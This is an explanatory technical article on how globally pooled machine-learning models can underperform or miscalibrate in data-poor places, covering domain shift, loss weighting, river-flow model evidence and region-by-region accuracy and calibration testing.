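# Global models that favour data-rich cities: detecting the problem, adapting to other places and recalibrating

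## Global models, data-rich cities and calibration

A global model is a single machine-learning model that learns from pooled data from many places and makes predictions in all of them. Researchers build such models to map poverty from satellite images, identify land use, and sort social media posts by sentiment during a disaster. A few places, often large cities, usually supply most of the examples, and the model may predict badly or overconfidently in the rest.

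Johnson, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms*, trained an existing program to guess where in the United States a tweet was written, using its words and a few details from the user's profile. They trained it on samples of 30,000 tweets with known locations. About 64% of the tweets came from large metropolitan counties and 9% from counties outside any metropolitan area. The program placed 23.0% of urban tweets within 100 kilometres of their true origin, but only 9.9% of rural ones. A developer who looked only at the overall figure of 20.6% would not see how poorly the program works on rural tweets.

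Cities supply more data than their populations alone would explain. Hecht and Stephens (2014), in *A Tale of Cities*, found that Twitter, Flickr and Foursquare had more users and more information per head inside metropolitan areas than outside them. The skew persists, and *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), a study of 2.6 billion posts, lists the over-representation of younger and urban users among its caveats. But a place is data-rich if it supplies many labelled training examples, so a rural district with a good survey can be data-rich while a large city without one is data-poor.

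### How pooled training weighs places

A domain is a set of data from one setting, here usually a city, region or country. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, formally defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs x and outcomes y, and treats the training data as a weighted mixture of these distributions. The sources are the places in the mixture, and the target is the place where someone wants to use the model. The target may be missing from the training data or, like many small towns, have a very low weight in it.

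Most models learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which the training procedure looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. Grouped by place, the average is

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ

where L₁ is the average loss in the first place and q₁ is that place's share of the examples. With the shares in the tweet study, lowering the urban loss by one unit would reduce the total as much as lowering the rural loss by seven. This matters little if one set of parameters can serve both groups well. If it cannot, ERM resolves the conflict in favour of the larger group.

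Johnson and colleagues saw the same incentive when they varied the mix of training tweets. The best overall precision, 21.0%, came from a model trained with a quarter of the rural tweets replaced by urban ones, but its rural precision fell to 6.8%. Unlike the rural loss, the overall gain of 0.4 points is well within the variation between training runs.

### Three ways in which places differ

A domain shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of inputs and outcomes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), for example, sets out the usual classification, which sorts shifts by the part of the joint distribution P(x, y) that changes.

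In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. Johnson and colleagues found that tweets from the most urban counties contain 25% more words directly tied to a place than tweets from the most rural ones. If a landmark's name refers to the same place whoever writes it, the rule that the model learned from urban tweets still holds for rural tweets, though they give the model fewer clues to location.

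In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Ma, Kamili and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Urban Divide*, sorted posts about the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California into negative, neutral and positive. Of the posts from Tulare, a non-urban city, 54.55% were negative, against 41.67% of those from urban Riverside. If posts with the same label read alike in both cities, this is label shift, and a model tuned to Riverside will underestimate the share of negative posts in Tulare. However, the percentages match 6/11 and 5/12, so they may rest on about a dozen posts per city, and a gap of this size between such small samples could easily be chance. Small samples often make label shift hardest to measure in data-poor places, where it is most likely to matter.

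In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input implies different outcomes in different places. Rural school districts cover more ground than urban ones, so, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a tweet that names a high school's mascot locates its author much less precisely in a rural area than in a city. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a predictive model estimates. Unlabelled posts from the target can reveal a change in P(x) but not, on their own, a change in P(y | x). Real towns and cities usually differ in several of these ways at once.

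### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the posts it gives a 30% chance of being negative are in fact negative. In symbols, P(y = 1 | prediction = p) = p for every probability p that the model gives.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's preferred answer is right. Ranking, which statisticians call discrimination, concerns whether cases that turn out positive get higher scores than those that do not. A model can do well on both and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the true probabilities in some town run from 5% to 40% and a model doubles each of them. The ranking of the cases does not change, but every probability is too high. Conversely, a model that gives every post the town's overall frequency of negative posts is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the posts, because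 it gives them all the same score.

The first pattern is well known in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that risk estimates may be too high for all patients even when discrimination is good, and that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (2024) reports what happened when researchers applied six existing risk models to a new population, 17,852 people from the HUNT study, a Norwegian health survey. All six models ranked people well, with an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.77 and 0.79, but overestimated their risk. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later developed hypertension had a higher score than one who did not. The researchers also calculated the net benefit of one of the six, the Framingham model, by weighing correctly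 treated patients against needlessly treated ones. At higher predictions the net benefit was negative, which means that acting on the model would have been worse than treating nobody. A simple recalibration corrected the level of risk without changing the ranking.

A model's calibration always depends on the population it is measured on. A model can be calibrated on the pooled data but miscalibrated in every place the data came from, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

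### Overfitting and domination by the majority

The phrase "overfitting to cities" can describe two different faults. The first is overfitting in the strict sense, where the model fits noise in the training sample that does not recur in new data. It then performs worse on new posts than on its training examples, even when both come from the same city. The second is domination by the majority, where the model learns a real pattern that recurs in the cities, at the expense of places where the pattern is different. Such a model performs well on new posts from the cities but badly on posts from a town where the pattern differs.

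A small calculation shows that the second fault needs no noise at all. Suppose that posts with a certain phrase are negative 20% of the time in cities and 80% of the time in small towns, that nothing else in a post reveals where it comes from, and that nine in ten of the training posts with the phrase come from cities. Under the usual loss functions, and with unlimited data, ERM arrives at

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

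The prediction is calibrated on the pool, where 26% of such posts are negative, but it is 6 points too high in the cities and 54 points too low in the towns. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would reduce overfitting in the strict sense but would not reduce these errors. Someone who mistakes them for overfitting may therefore pay for more data without correcting them.

The mix of training data seems to explain only part of the rural deficit in the tweet study. When Johnson and colleagues raised the rural share of the training tweets from 9% to 15%, to match the rural share of the population, rural precision rose only from 9.9% to 10.5%. It fell to 4.9% when they trained the model on urban tweets alone, and rose to 17.9% when they trained it on rural tweets alone. Even the model trained only on rural tweets located them less well than the ordinary mixed model located urban ones,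 and Johnson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the program's design.

They also tested a second program, which infers a user's home from the locations of the user's contacts. It too favoured urban users at first, with 25.7% precision against 20.6% for rural users. After they balanced the sample, precision was 39.2% for rural users and 20.6% for urban ones, although the program could still offer a location for fewer of the rural users. The same imbalance in the data can therefore affect two models quite differently.

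### The claim and its source

According to Ma and colleagues, models trained only at the global level "tend to overfit data-rich urban centers" and produce "unstable or poorly calibrated predictions elsewhere". This sentence contains three claims:

1. The global model fits data-rich cities closely.
2. Its predictions are unstable in other places.
3. Its predictions are poorly calibrated in other places.

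Each could be true without the others. The first could refer to either of the two faults above. The second is also vague because "unstable" might mean that predictions for a town change when someone retrains the model on a new sample, or that the model's quality varies widely from one town to the next.

For support, Ma and colleagues cite one paper, *Domain-Adaptive Continual Meta-Learning for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with theirs. Sun and colleagues predicted daily water temperatures in eight stream segments of the Delaware River Basin, on the east coast of the United States, from the weather and each segment's physical features, using records from 1980 to 2020. They address concept shift over time. In one of their examples, cold water from an upstream reservoir causes a sharp drop in temperature in mid-June, and a model that relies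 on the pattern of late May makes large errors.

Their method divides the record into short intervals and groups those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions. When conditions change, it updates the model with both the latest data and earlier data from similar conditions. They scored it by root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in degrees that gives extra weight to large misses. On all eight segments, the method had the lowest error of the ten they compared, between 0.8 and 1.5 degrees. A standard neural network trained on data up to 2014 and not updated afterwards had errors between 1.1 and 2.0 degrees.

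This is decent evidence that a fixed model can fall behind when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, but not evidence about cities, because a "domain" in the paper is a group of time intervals. The paper uses "overfit" and "unstable" to describe a rival method that followed the most recent data too closely. Sun and colleagues chose the eight segments with the fewest missing observations, so they did not compare data-rich with data-poor places. Their model outputs a temperature, not probabilities, so they could not test the relevant kind of calibration.

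The wildfire experiments do not supply the missing evidence. Ma and colleagues list better calibration among their contributions, but they report only accuracy, recall (the share of each class that the model finds) and F1 (a score that combines missed cases with false alarms). They do not compare accuracy in their 13 urban cities with accuracy in their 16 non-urban ones. Their global model that used text alone had an accuracy of 0.7143, an average recall of 0.3333 and an F1 of 0.2778. A model that gives every post the most common label would get exactly those scores, so the global model did not fail by fitting the cities too closely.

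In October 2026 an overlapping team published a successor, *Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds posts about Hurricane Helene in Florida. It omits the sentence about overfitting from the method overview and the river paper from the references, leaving a milder statement that uneven participation can bias crisis systems toward data-rich locations. It also reports no calibration measure. Both papers cite the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, along with a second benchmark, for the statement that sentiment models degrade sharply in a new geography or type of event. The sentiment data in the Koh benchmark are product reviews, and the domains are individual reviewers, so it provides no evidence about sentiment across places.

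The claim therefore needs other evidence, and the existing evidence is mixed. Koh and colleagues describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images correctly for 55.3% of images in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. They also looked at object recognition for self-driving cars across locations, but left it out of their benchmark because performance did not drop appreciably. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) reports on models that use demographic factors to predict how biased a city's mobility data are. These models generally did best in the city they were trained on, but one trained on Los Angeles did better in San Antonio than on unseen data from Los Angeles. Training on pooled data from nine cities improved performance marginally in Houston, San Diego and San Jose.

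Johnson and colleagues trained each model in the tweet study five times on different samples and reported the spread, which gives a rough test of stability. The text-based model's precision varied less for rural users (±0.4 points) than for urban users (±3.0). The contact-based model's precision varied more for rural users (±1.7 against ±0.4), though the small number of rural users may explain some of that. The text-based model was consistently poor for rural users, so retraining it and comparing the scores would not reveal the problem.

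## Finding out why pooled training fails a place

A pooled model can have a high error in a data-poor place for at least six reasons, which need different remedies. For example, more local labels will not help much if the labels are wrong, and a larger model will not help if nobody recorded the variable that sets the place apart. One reason is that small places have little weight in the average loss, and a short derivation gives the exact effect of this.

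### Why a region with 1% of the data barely moves the fit

ERM minimises q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ, the sum of each region's average loss times its share of the training examples. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, a study of how the make-up of training data affects each group, split the error over a whole population in the same way. At the minimum, no small change in the parameters can lower the sum, so

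q₁∇L₁ + q₂∇L₂ + … + qₖ∇Lₖ = 0

where ∇Lᵣ, the gradient, measures how fast region r's loss changes as each parameter changes. For a region with 1% of the data, the gradient counts for only a hundredth of its size. ERM will therefore pass over a change that lowers the loss there by a full unit if the change raises the average loss elsewhere by more than 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.

If each region's loss is a quadratic of the same shape, centred on that region's own best parameters θᵣ, the pooled loss is lowest at the weighted average q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + … + qₖθₖ, where qᵣ is region r's share of the data. A region with 1% of the data therefore moves the fit 1% of the way from the other regions' optimum towards its own.

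The regions' weights have no effect if the inputs reveal where a case comes from and the model is flexible enough to treat the regions differently. The model can then minimise the loss in every region at once, and at that point each region's gradient is zero regardless of its weight.

### An example with two slopes

Suppose that an outcome y equals some multiple of one input x, plus random noise. The true multiple, or slope, is 2 in the city and 0.5 in rural areas. The city supplies 90% of the data, and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in both places. A model that predicts bx has an expected squared error of (b − β)² plus the noise variance in a place with true slope β. The term (b − β)² is the excess error, the part that a better slope would remove. ERM minimises

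0.9(b − 2)² + 0.1(b − 0.5)²

and setting the derivative to zero gives b = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85.

| Fit | Slope | Excess error, city | Excess error, rural | Average over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.85 | 0.0225 | 1.8225 | 0.2025 |
| Equal weight for each place | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Separate slopes, unlimited data | 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled slope's excess error is 81 times as large in rural areas as in the city. Equal weights, the simplest reweighting method, remove that inequality but nearly triple the average error and raise the city's error 25-fold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a rural error matters compared with an urban one.

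The pooled model is too simple for the data, not overfitted, since no single slope can equal both 2 and 0.5.

Separate slopes remove both errors, but leave few cases for estimating the rural slope. With n rural cases and a noise variance of 1, the estimate has an excess error of roughly 1/n. Ten cases would give about 0.1, far below the pooled slope's 1.8225. But if the true rural slope were 1.9, the pooled slope would be 1.99 and its rural excess error only 0.0081. A separate rural slope would then need more than about 120 cases to do better. Pooling therefore helps a data-poor place when the difference between places is small compared with the error of a local estimate, and hurts when the difference is large.

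### Causes and symptoms

Five other faults can produce the same poor score as a model that is too simple, and each tends to leave a different symptom.

| Cause | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Model too simple | Error is high even on the place's own training examples, but the same kind of model does well when trained on that place alone. |
| Missing inputs | Cases with the same recorded inputs have different outcomes, and the model predicts something close to their average. Adding the missing variable closes the gap. |
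| Concept shift | For similar inputs, predictions are consistently too high in one place and too low in another, and no available variable explains the difference. |
| Noisier local labels | Repeated measurements of the same cases disagree, and error stays high even for a model trained on many local labels. |
| Features learned from city data | Retraining only the model's last layer on local labels helps little, while retraining the whole model on the same labels helps a lot. |
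| Overfitting to a small group | Error is low on the place's training examples but high on new cases from the same place. |

Missing inputs and concept shift are hard to tell apart because in both cases the same recorded inputs lead to different outcomes. If dams are common in one region and rare in another, and the data do not record them, P(y | x) will differ between the regions even though the physics is the same. The practical question is whether anyone can measure the missing variable. In the tweet study, a model that was also given the size of each school district might learn one rule for urban and rural mascots. Such a variable is harder to find when annotators in two towns have different standards for calling a post negative.

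Hydrology offers examples of missing inputs. Most of the river models below are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence of daily weather and retain information from earlier days. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) points out that an LSTM can return the mean flow for river basins that its inputs do not distinguish. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) reports that such models performed poorly in a data-poor basin in southern Africa, perhaps because the inputs do not cover water transfers between basins. One could test this guess by adding records of the transfers and checking whether the error falls.

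Training a model only on local data also helps show what kind of variable is missing. If the variable is constant within the place, like the bedrock, the local model learns its effect from the data and does well. If the variable changes from day to day, like releases from a dam, the local model fails too.

Random noise in local labels makes a model look worse than it is, because the test labels are noisy too. If two annotators disagree on a fifth of rural posts, part of the model's apparent error comes from the annotators. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a model can learn them and still score well on test labels that share them. Rolf and colleagues warn that if annotators consistently misrepresent a group, collecting data to maximise accuracy on those labels will not serve the real aim.

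Pooled training can fail a place because of the features a neural network learns. The early layers turn the inputs into features, and the last layer turns the features into a prediction. If most training images show cities, the early layers may discard details that matter only elsewhere, and the last layer cannot recover them, however it is trained.

*Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* (Qu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how a place is described can affect how well a model works there. They trained LSTMs on 671 river basins in the United States, once with 17 conventional attributes describing each basin and once with 64 numbers from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model trained on satellite images sampled evenly across the globe. The two versions did almost equally well in basins that were in the training data.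 The satellite version did better in new basins, but its advantage disappeared when a whole type of basin was missing from training.

Qu and colleagues also replaced the 64 numbers with random ones, which contain no information about a basin but can still identify it. In the training basins the model did about as well as before, even in years it had not seen. In new basins its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) was 0.137, against 0.612 with the satellite numbers. NSE is the standard score for river models:

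NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's mean flow scores 0. The version with random numbers had apparently memorised the basins, and testing it only on years left out of training, in the same basins, would not have revealed this. Someone who wants to use a model in a new place should therefore test it on whole places left out of training.

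Overfitting is a particular risk for small groups. In some experiments, Rolf and colleagues added group membership to the inputs, which lets a model fit something like a separate slope for each group. Errors for groups with very few examples then tended to grow more sharply, probably because the model had too little data to learn what was specific to them.

### How much a group's own data are worth

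To decide whether to collect more local data, it helps to know how much of a place's error comes from a shortage of its own examples. Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law for this. For a group with n_g training examples out of n in total,

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even if the new data come from other groups. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. All five constants can differ between groups.

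In a simple case where two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts, a group's expected squared error is the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g plus a term of order d/n, where n_g is the group's sample size, n is the total sample size and d is the number of inputs. The 1/n_g term depends on the group's sample size because only its own data help to estimate its intercept, and the d/n term depends on the total because both groups' data help to estimate the shared slopes.

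Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets and found large differences. In one task, a model had to tell whether the subject of a picture moves by air or by land. For pictures of animals, τ was close to zero, so adding pictures of vehicles did almost nothing to reduce the error. According to the fitted values, increasing the number of animal pictures from 500 to 5,000 cuts the error from about 20% to 7%.

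In another task, a model predicted star ratings from book reviews. Raising the number of history reviews from 2,500 to 25,000 while keeping the total at 50,000 lowers the fitted error for history books by only 0.002 stars. Raising the total from 5,000 to 50,000 while keeping the history reviews at 2,500 lowers it by about 0.15 stars. A place where error responds to data as it did for the animal pictures needs its own labels, while one where it responds as it did for the history books can rely mostly on labels from other places.

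The law also implies that sampling in proportion to population is often not best, even for average accuracy. If the constants are the same for all groups, the best sample includes a larger share of examples from small groups than their share of the population. With p = 1, a region with 10% of the people should supply 25% of the examples.

These formulas are an unreliable basis for planning. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study with 2,500 reviews from each of two genres and used the fitted formula to choose the mix for a new sample of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

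A deeper problem is that, under the law, data from other groups can never do harm. In the two-slope example, the rural excess error is 2.25(1 − a)², where a is the rural share of the data, so adding urban cases increases it. Rolf and colleagues found such harm in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study, which contained only benign lesions, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When they left it out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

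In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100%. They repeated this for many ways of grouping chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Depending on the grouping, the fitted gain in accuracy from no share to a full share ranged from nothing to 14 percentage points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them.

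Alloula and colleagues also tried power laws, but the fits changed so much with small changes in the data that they used straight lines instead. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor its poor initial accuracy reliably predicted how much it would gain from a larger share. A small share of the data is therefore weak evidence that a place needs more. Groups whose features lay further apart inside the model did gain more from a larger share.

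### River flow, the strongest case for pooling

Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have flow gauges, and richer countries tend to have longer public records. Traditional models need such records for calibration (in hydrology, adjusting a model's parameters to fit a river), so they are hardest to use in many of the places most vulnerable to floods.

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained LSTMs on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and predicted flow at the gauges in each group with a model trained on the other nine groups, for years that were also left out of training. The models used weather data and basin attributes as inputs, but no flow measurements. They compared the predictions with those of GloFAS, the global flood model of the European Union's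 Copernicus programme.

The LSTMs had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 64% of gauges for one-year floods (those of a size that recurs once a year on average), 70% for two-year floods, 60% for five-year floods and 49% for ten-year floods. Their forecasts of one- to five-year floods, made five days ahead, were about as reliable as GloFAS estimates for the same day. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges.

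The LSTMs trained on pooled data still performed unevenly across continents. For five-year floods, their mean F1 was 0.21 in South America and 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. The relative gap between the best and worst continents was as large as it was for GloFAS.

Since GloFAS is a different kind of model, this result does not show how much of the gain came from pooling. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared an LSTM trained on 531 basins in the United States together with LSTMs trained on each basin separately. Both approaches were tested in the same basins, in years not used for training. The pooled model was more accurate overall, and the median NSE kept rising as basins were added, up to all 531. Training on groups of similar basins worked better than training on random groups of the same size,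 but not as well as training on the full set.

Pooling also helped with extreme flows. An LSTM of this design cannot output flows above a limit that depends on its training. In the test years, more than 6,000 observed flows exceeded that limit for the single-basin models, but only 10 did for the pooled model. However, the pooled model was not the best in every basin, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the exceptions.

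By contrast, two traditional hydrological models were less accurate when researchers calibrated them on many basins together. This resembles the two-slope example, in which one rigid rule is applied to places that differ. But a traditional model can also do well if it has a good way to derive each basin's parameters from its attributes. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* describes such a model, which had a median NSE of 0.755 in 64 British basins left out of its training, compared with 0.723 and 0.714 for two LSTMs.

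Later work extends the result beyond the United States. Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, trained an LSTM on 6,375 basins worldwide and examined a random 159 of them. The median NSE was 0.541 for models each trained on a single basin, 0.583 for the global model, and 0.625 for the global model after fine-tuning on each basin. *Learning global river system hydrodynamics with a topology-informed foundation model* (2026) reports tests at 1,996 gauges, each left out of training in turn. Initial training on global data raised the skill score by 0.050 and helped most where local data were scarce.

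Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multiple Basin Training Strategy Guarantee Superior Machine Learning Performance*, dispute the general rule. They compared the global model of Nearing and colleagues with published regional LSTMs. The regional models did better at 29 of 32 gauges in the United States, and the global model did not outperform them at any of 139 gauges in Great Britain. However, the regional models were also pooled, trained on hundreds of basins, and may have had better weather data. The comparison is therefore a reason not to assume that the widest pool is best, but it provides little evidence about whether pooling itself helps.

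Tran and colleagues also trained single-basin models at 609 sites around the world, and report that these beat the global model at 46% of sites. That figure favours the local models because it uses the best of five at each site, chosen by their test results. Two of the stronger local designs won at 39% and 35% of sites on their own. A sixth design won at 81%, but it also used recent flow measurements, which an ungauged river does not have.

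Qu and colleagues likewise conclude that more basins are not always better. For each of 100 target basins, they trained models on seven sets of other basins, ranging from the 100 most similar to all 670. With satellite descriptions of the basins, 16% of targets had their best score with all 670, and about 60% had it with 400 or fewer. But four of the seven sets had 400 basins or fewer, so if size made no difference, the figures would be about 14% and 57% by chance. The result is consistent with the view that adding data beyond the 100 most similar basins makes little difference to a typical target.

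### Why rivers suit pooling, and where it breaks down

Rivers have several advantages for a global model. Rain that falls on a basin evaporates, stays there or flows out, and the physics is the same everywhere. Satellites and weather models provide inputs worldwide in a common format. The inputs also include many of the things that make basins differ, such as climate, elevation and area, so the model can learn to respond differently to different basins. Flow per unit of area means the same thing in every country. Researchers can also check some of the data, as Nearing and colleagues did when they removed gauges whose reported drainage area differed by more than 20% from the area on a map. Social media posts have few of these advantages, since the meaning of a phrase can depend on local knowledge that no global dataset records.

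Even for rivers, the training data need to include places similar to the target. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, sorts basins into six types by their attributes and leaves out one type at a time. The NSE of an LSTM fell from 0.674 in monitored basins to 0.484 in basins of a type missing from its training data. That was still better than a conventional regional model, which scored 0.416, but two newer kinds of neural network did worse than the regional model.

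Glacier basins are a harder test. In *Generalization of Deep Learning Models to Ungauged Glacierized Basins*, Maharjan, Gleason and Brown (2026) used 2,845 basins, 283 of them with glaciers. When the training data included other glacier basins, three kinds of model reached a median NSE between 0.66 and 0.71 in glacier basins held out of training. Without glacier basins in the training data, the median for an LSTM fell as low as −1.43, far worse than predicting each river's mean flow. A larger training set, still without glaciers, raised it only to −0.96. None of the 2,845 basins is in Asia or Africa, so the study could not test its models in the Himalayas.

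## Measuring accuracy and calibration place by place

A single score for all river basins could easily have hidden the failure in glacier basins. Someone deciding whether to trust a global model in a particular place needs a score for that place, an estimate of how much chance could have affected that score, and test cases that resemble the intended use.

### Scoring each region

A sound test has five steps:

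1. Choose the regions before looking at any results.
2. If people will use the model in new regions, leave whole regions out of training and test on those.
3. Report every region's score with its number of test cases and a 95% interval.
4. Report the worst region beside the average.
5. Check any surprising regional result on new cases from the same region.

The first step matters because there are many ways to divide a map, and some will show a large gap by chance. Regions also need to be small enough to show local differences but large enough to contain enough data. FMoW, the satellite land-use dataset in the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, divides the world into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. *OT on the Map* (2026) points out that places within a continent vary a great deal, and instead uses the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. This gives every region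 enough data but leaves out data-poor countries, where users most need a test. An alternative is to group small countries in advance by something likely to matter, such as climate or income.

For an accuracy a measured on n independent cases, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

An accuracy of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 73% when measured on 1,000 cases, and 57% to 83% when measured on 50. The interval should be wider if the cases come in clusters, because a model's results on images from the same town tend to be alike. For n cases in total, with m cases per town and a correlation r between cases from the same town, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). If r is 0.1, 500 images split evenly across ten towns give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

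The score of the lowest-scoring region underestimates the model's true accuracy there, on average, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten regions. With 50 test cases per region, the lowest-scoring region will score about 60% on average. With 1,000 cases per region, it will score about 68%. A poor result therefore needs checking on new cases.

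Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, had this problem with wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Even after restricting the test to the 35 camera locations with at least 50 images, they found the score for the worst location close to useless, so they reported the average over locations instead. Very small samples can also make a score unstable between training runs. Koh and colleagues tested a wheat-detection model on eight images from one Australian session. Its accuracy averaged 76.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. Most images from that session contain no wheat heads, and an empty image can score only 0% or 100%.

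An average over all cases mostly reflects the data-rich regions, so a report should also give the average of the regional scores, which counts each region equally.

### Random and spatial splits

A random split assigns individual cases to training or testing at random, so most test cases have training cases nearby. A spatial split holds out whole areas for testing. Researchers who make maps disagree about which is fairer. Critics of random splits point out that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a model can score well by roughly copying the nearest label, which doesn't help in a country without labels. Critics of spatial splits reply that most maps cover the same area as their labels, and that a test should not penalise a model for extrapolating badly if it won't be used to extrapolate.

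A model's accuracy depends on how far the places where it is used are from its labels. Suppose that an outcome has variance 1 across a map, that its correlation between two places d kilometres apart is e^(−d/50), and that the model's only information is the nearest label. At a place d kilometres from that label, the best linear prediction has an expected squared error of 1 − e^(−2d/50).

If the labels cluster in cities, a test label chosen with a random split might be 5 kilometres from the nearest training label, which gives an error of 0.18. A typical village in the same country might be 30 kilometres from the nearest label, with an error of 0.70. A spatial split that puts 100 kilometres between test and training places would give an error of 0.98. The random split therefore greatly underestimates the error for these villages, and the spatial split overestimates it. The spatial split is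 about right for mapping a neighbouring country that has no labels.

| Intended use | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| New cases in places that supplied training data | Leave out random cases from each place, or the latest cases if the model will make forecasts |
| Unlabelled places within the sampled area | Collect test labels at sites drawn at random from the whole area, or leave out blocks whose distance from the training data matches that of the places of use |
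| Regions without training data | Leave out whole regions, including any type of region that the training data will lack |

The river models that had memorised their basins show how much the choice of test can matter. Some benchmarks now test models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) provides five environmental tasks with global data, each with one test set that resembles the training data and one that does not. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) pairs datasets that differ in location, time, sensor, scale or source. The eight geospatial models tested did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar dataset of each pair. General-purpose vision models were about as robust as the geospatial ones.

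A model may score lower in a new region because it lacked training data from there or because the task there is harder. Koh and colleagues separated the two explanations in the wheat dataset. Their model, trained on European images, had an accuracy of 77.1% on new images from the same European sessions and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia, a gap of about 26 points. They then trained a second model, replacing some of the European images with half of the images from the new continents and keeping the training set the same size. On the other half, the second model scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%. This difference of 13.7 points is a better estimate of the effect of lacking local data, and it is only about half of the original gap.

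The results for single sites differed widely:

| Site | European training data only | With some local training data |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 48.9% | 73.3% |
| Maricopa, Arizona (first session) | 17.9% | 48.9% |

The European model did not need local training images in Saskatoon. It did badly in Kansas, but training on local images solved most of the problem. The Arizona images were hard even for a model trained on similar ones, because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat. The European model's scores alone would not show that Kansas needed local labels and that Arizona probably needed better photographs as well. Comparing the European model with a locally trained one requires a fair number of local labels, so it is often impossible in the places where it would be most useful.

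### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the predictions are too high. Each point should be shown with its number of cases and an uncertainty interval, because a point based on five cases otherwise looks the same as one based on five thousand.

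The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. For models that choose among several classes, researchers usually apply the formula to the model's confidence in its preferred class and compare this with how often that class is right. The ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A signed version, average confidence minus accuracy, does, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in it.

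The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The score improves with both calibration and the ability to distinguish positive cases from negative ones, and it needs no bins. But it depends on how common the event is. A model that predicts the local frequency for every case scores 0.25 where half the cases are positive and 0.09 where a tenth are, although it is perfectly calibrated in both places. An analyst comparing places should therefore compare each score with that of this constant forecast in the same place.

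The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The slope b is 1 for a calibrated model. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, for example, events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happen 25% of the time. To see whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, statisticians usually fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept alone. Zero is then ideal, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. With an intercept of −1, events forecast at 60% happen about 36% of the time.

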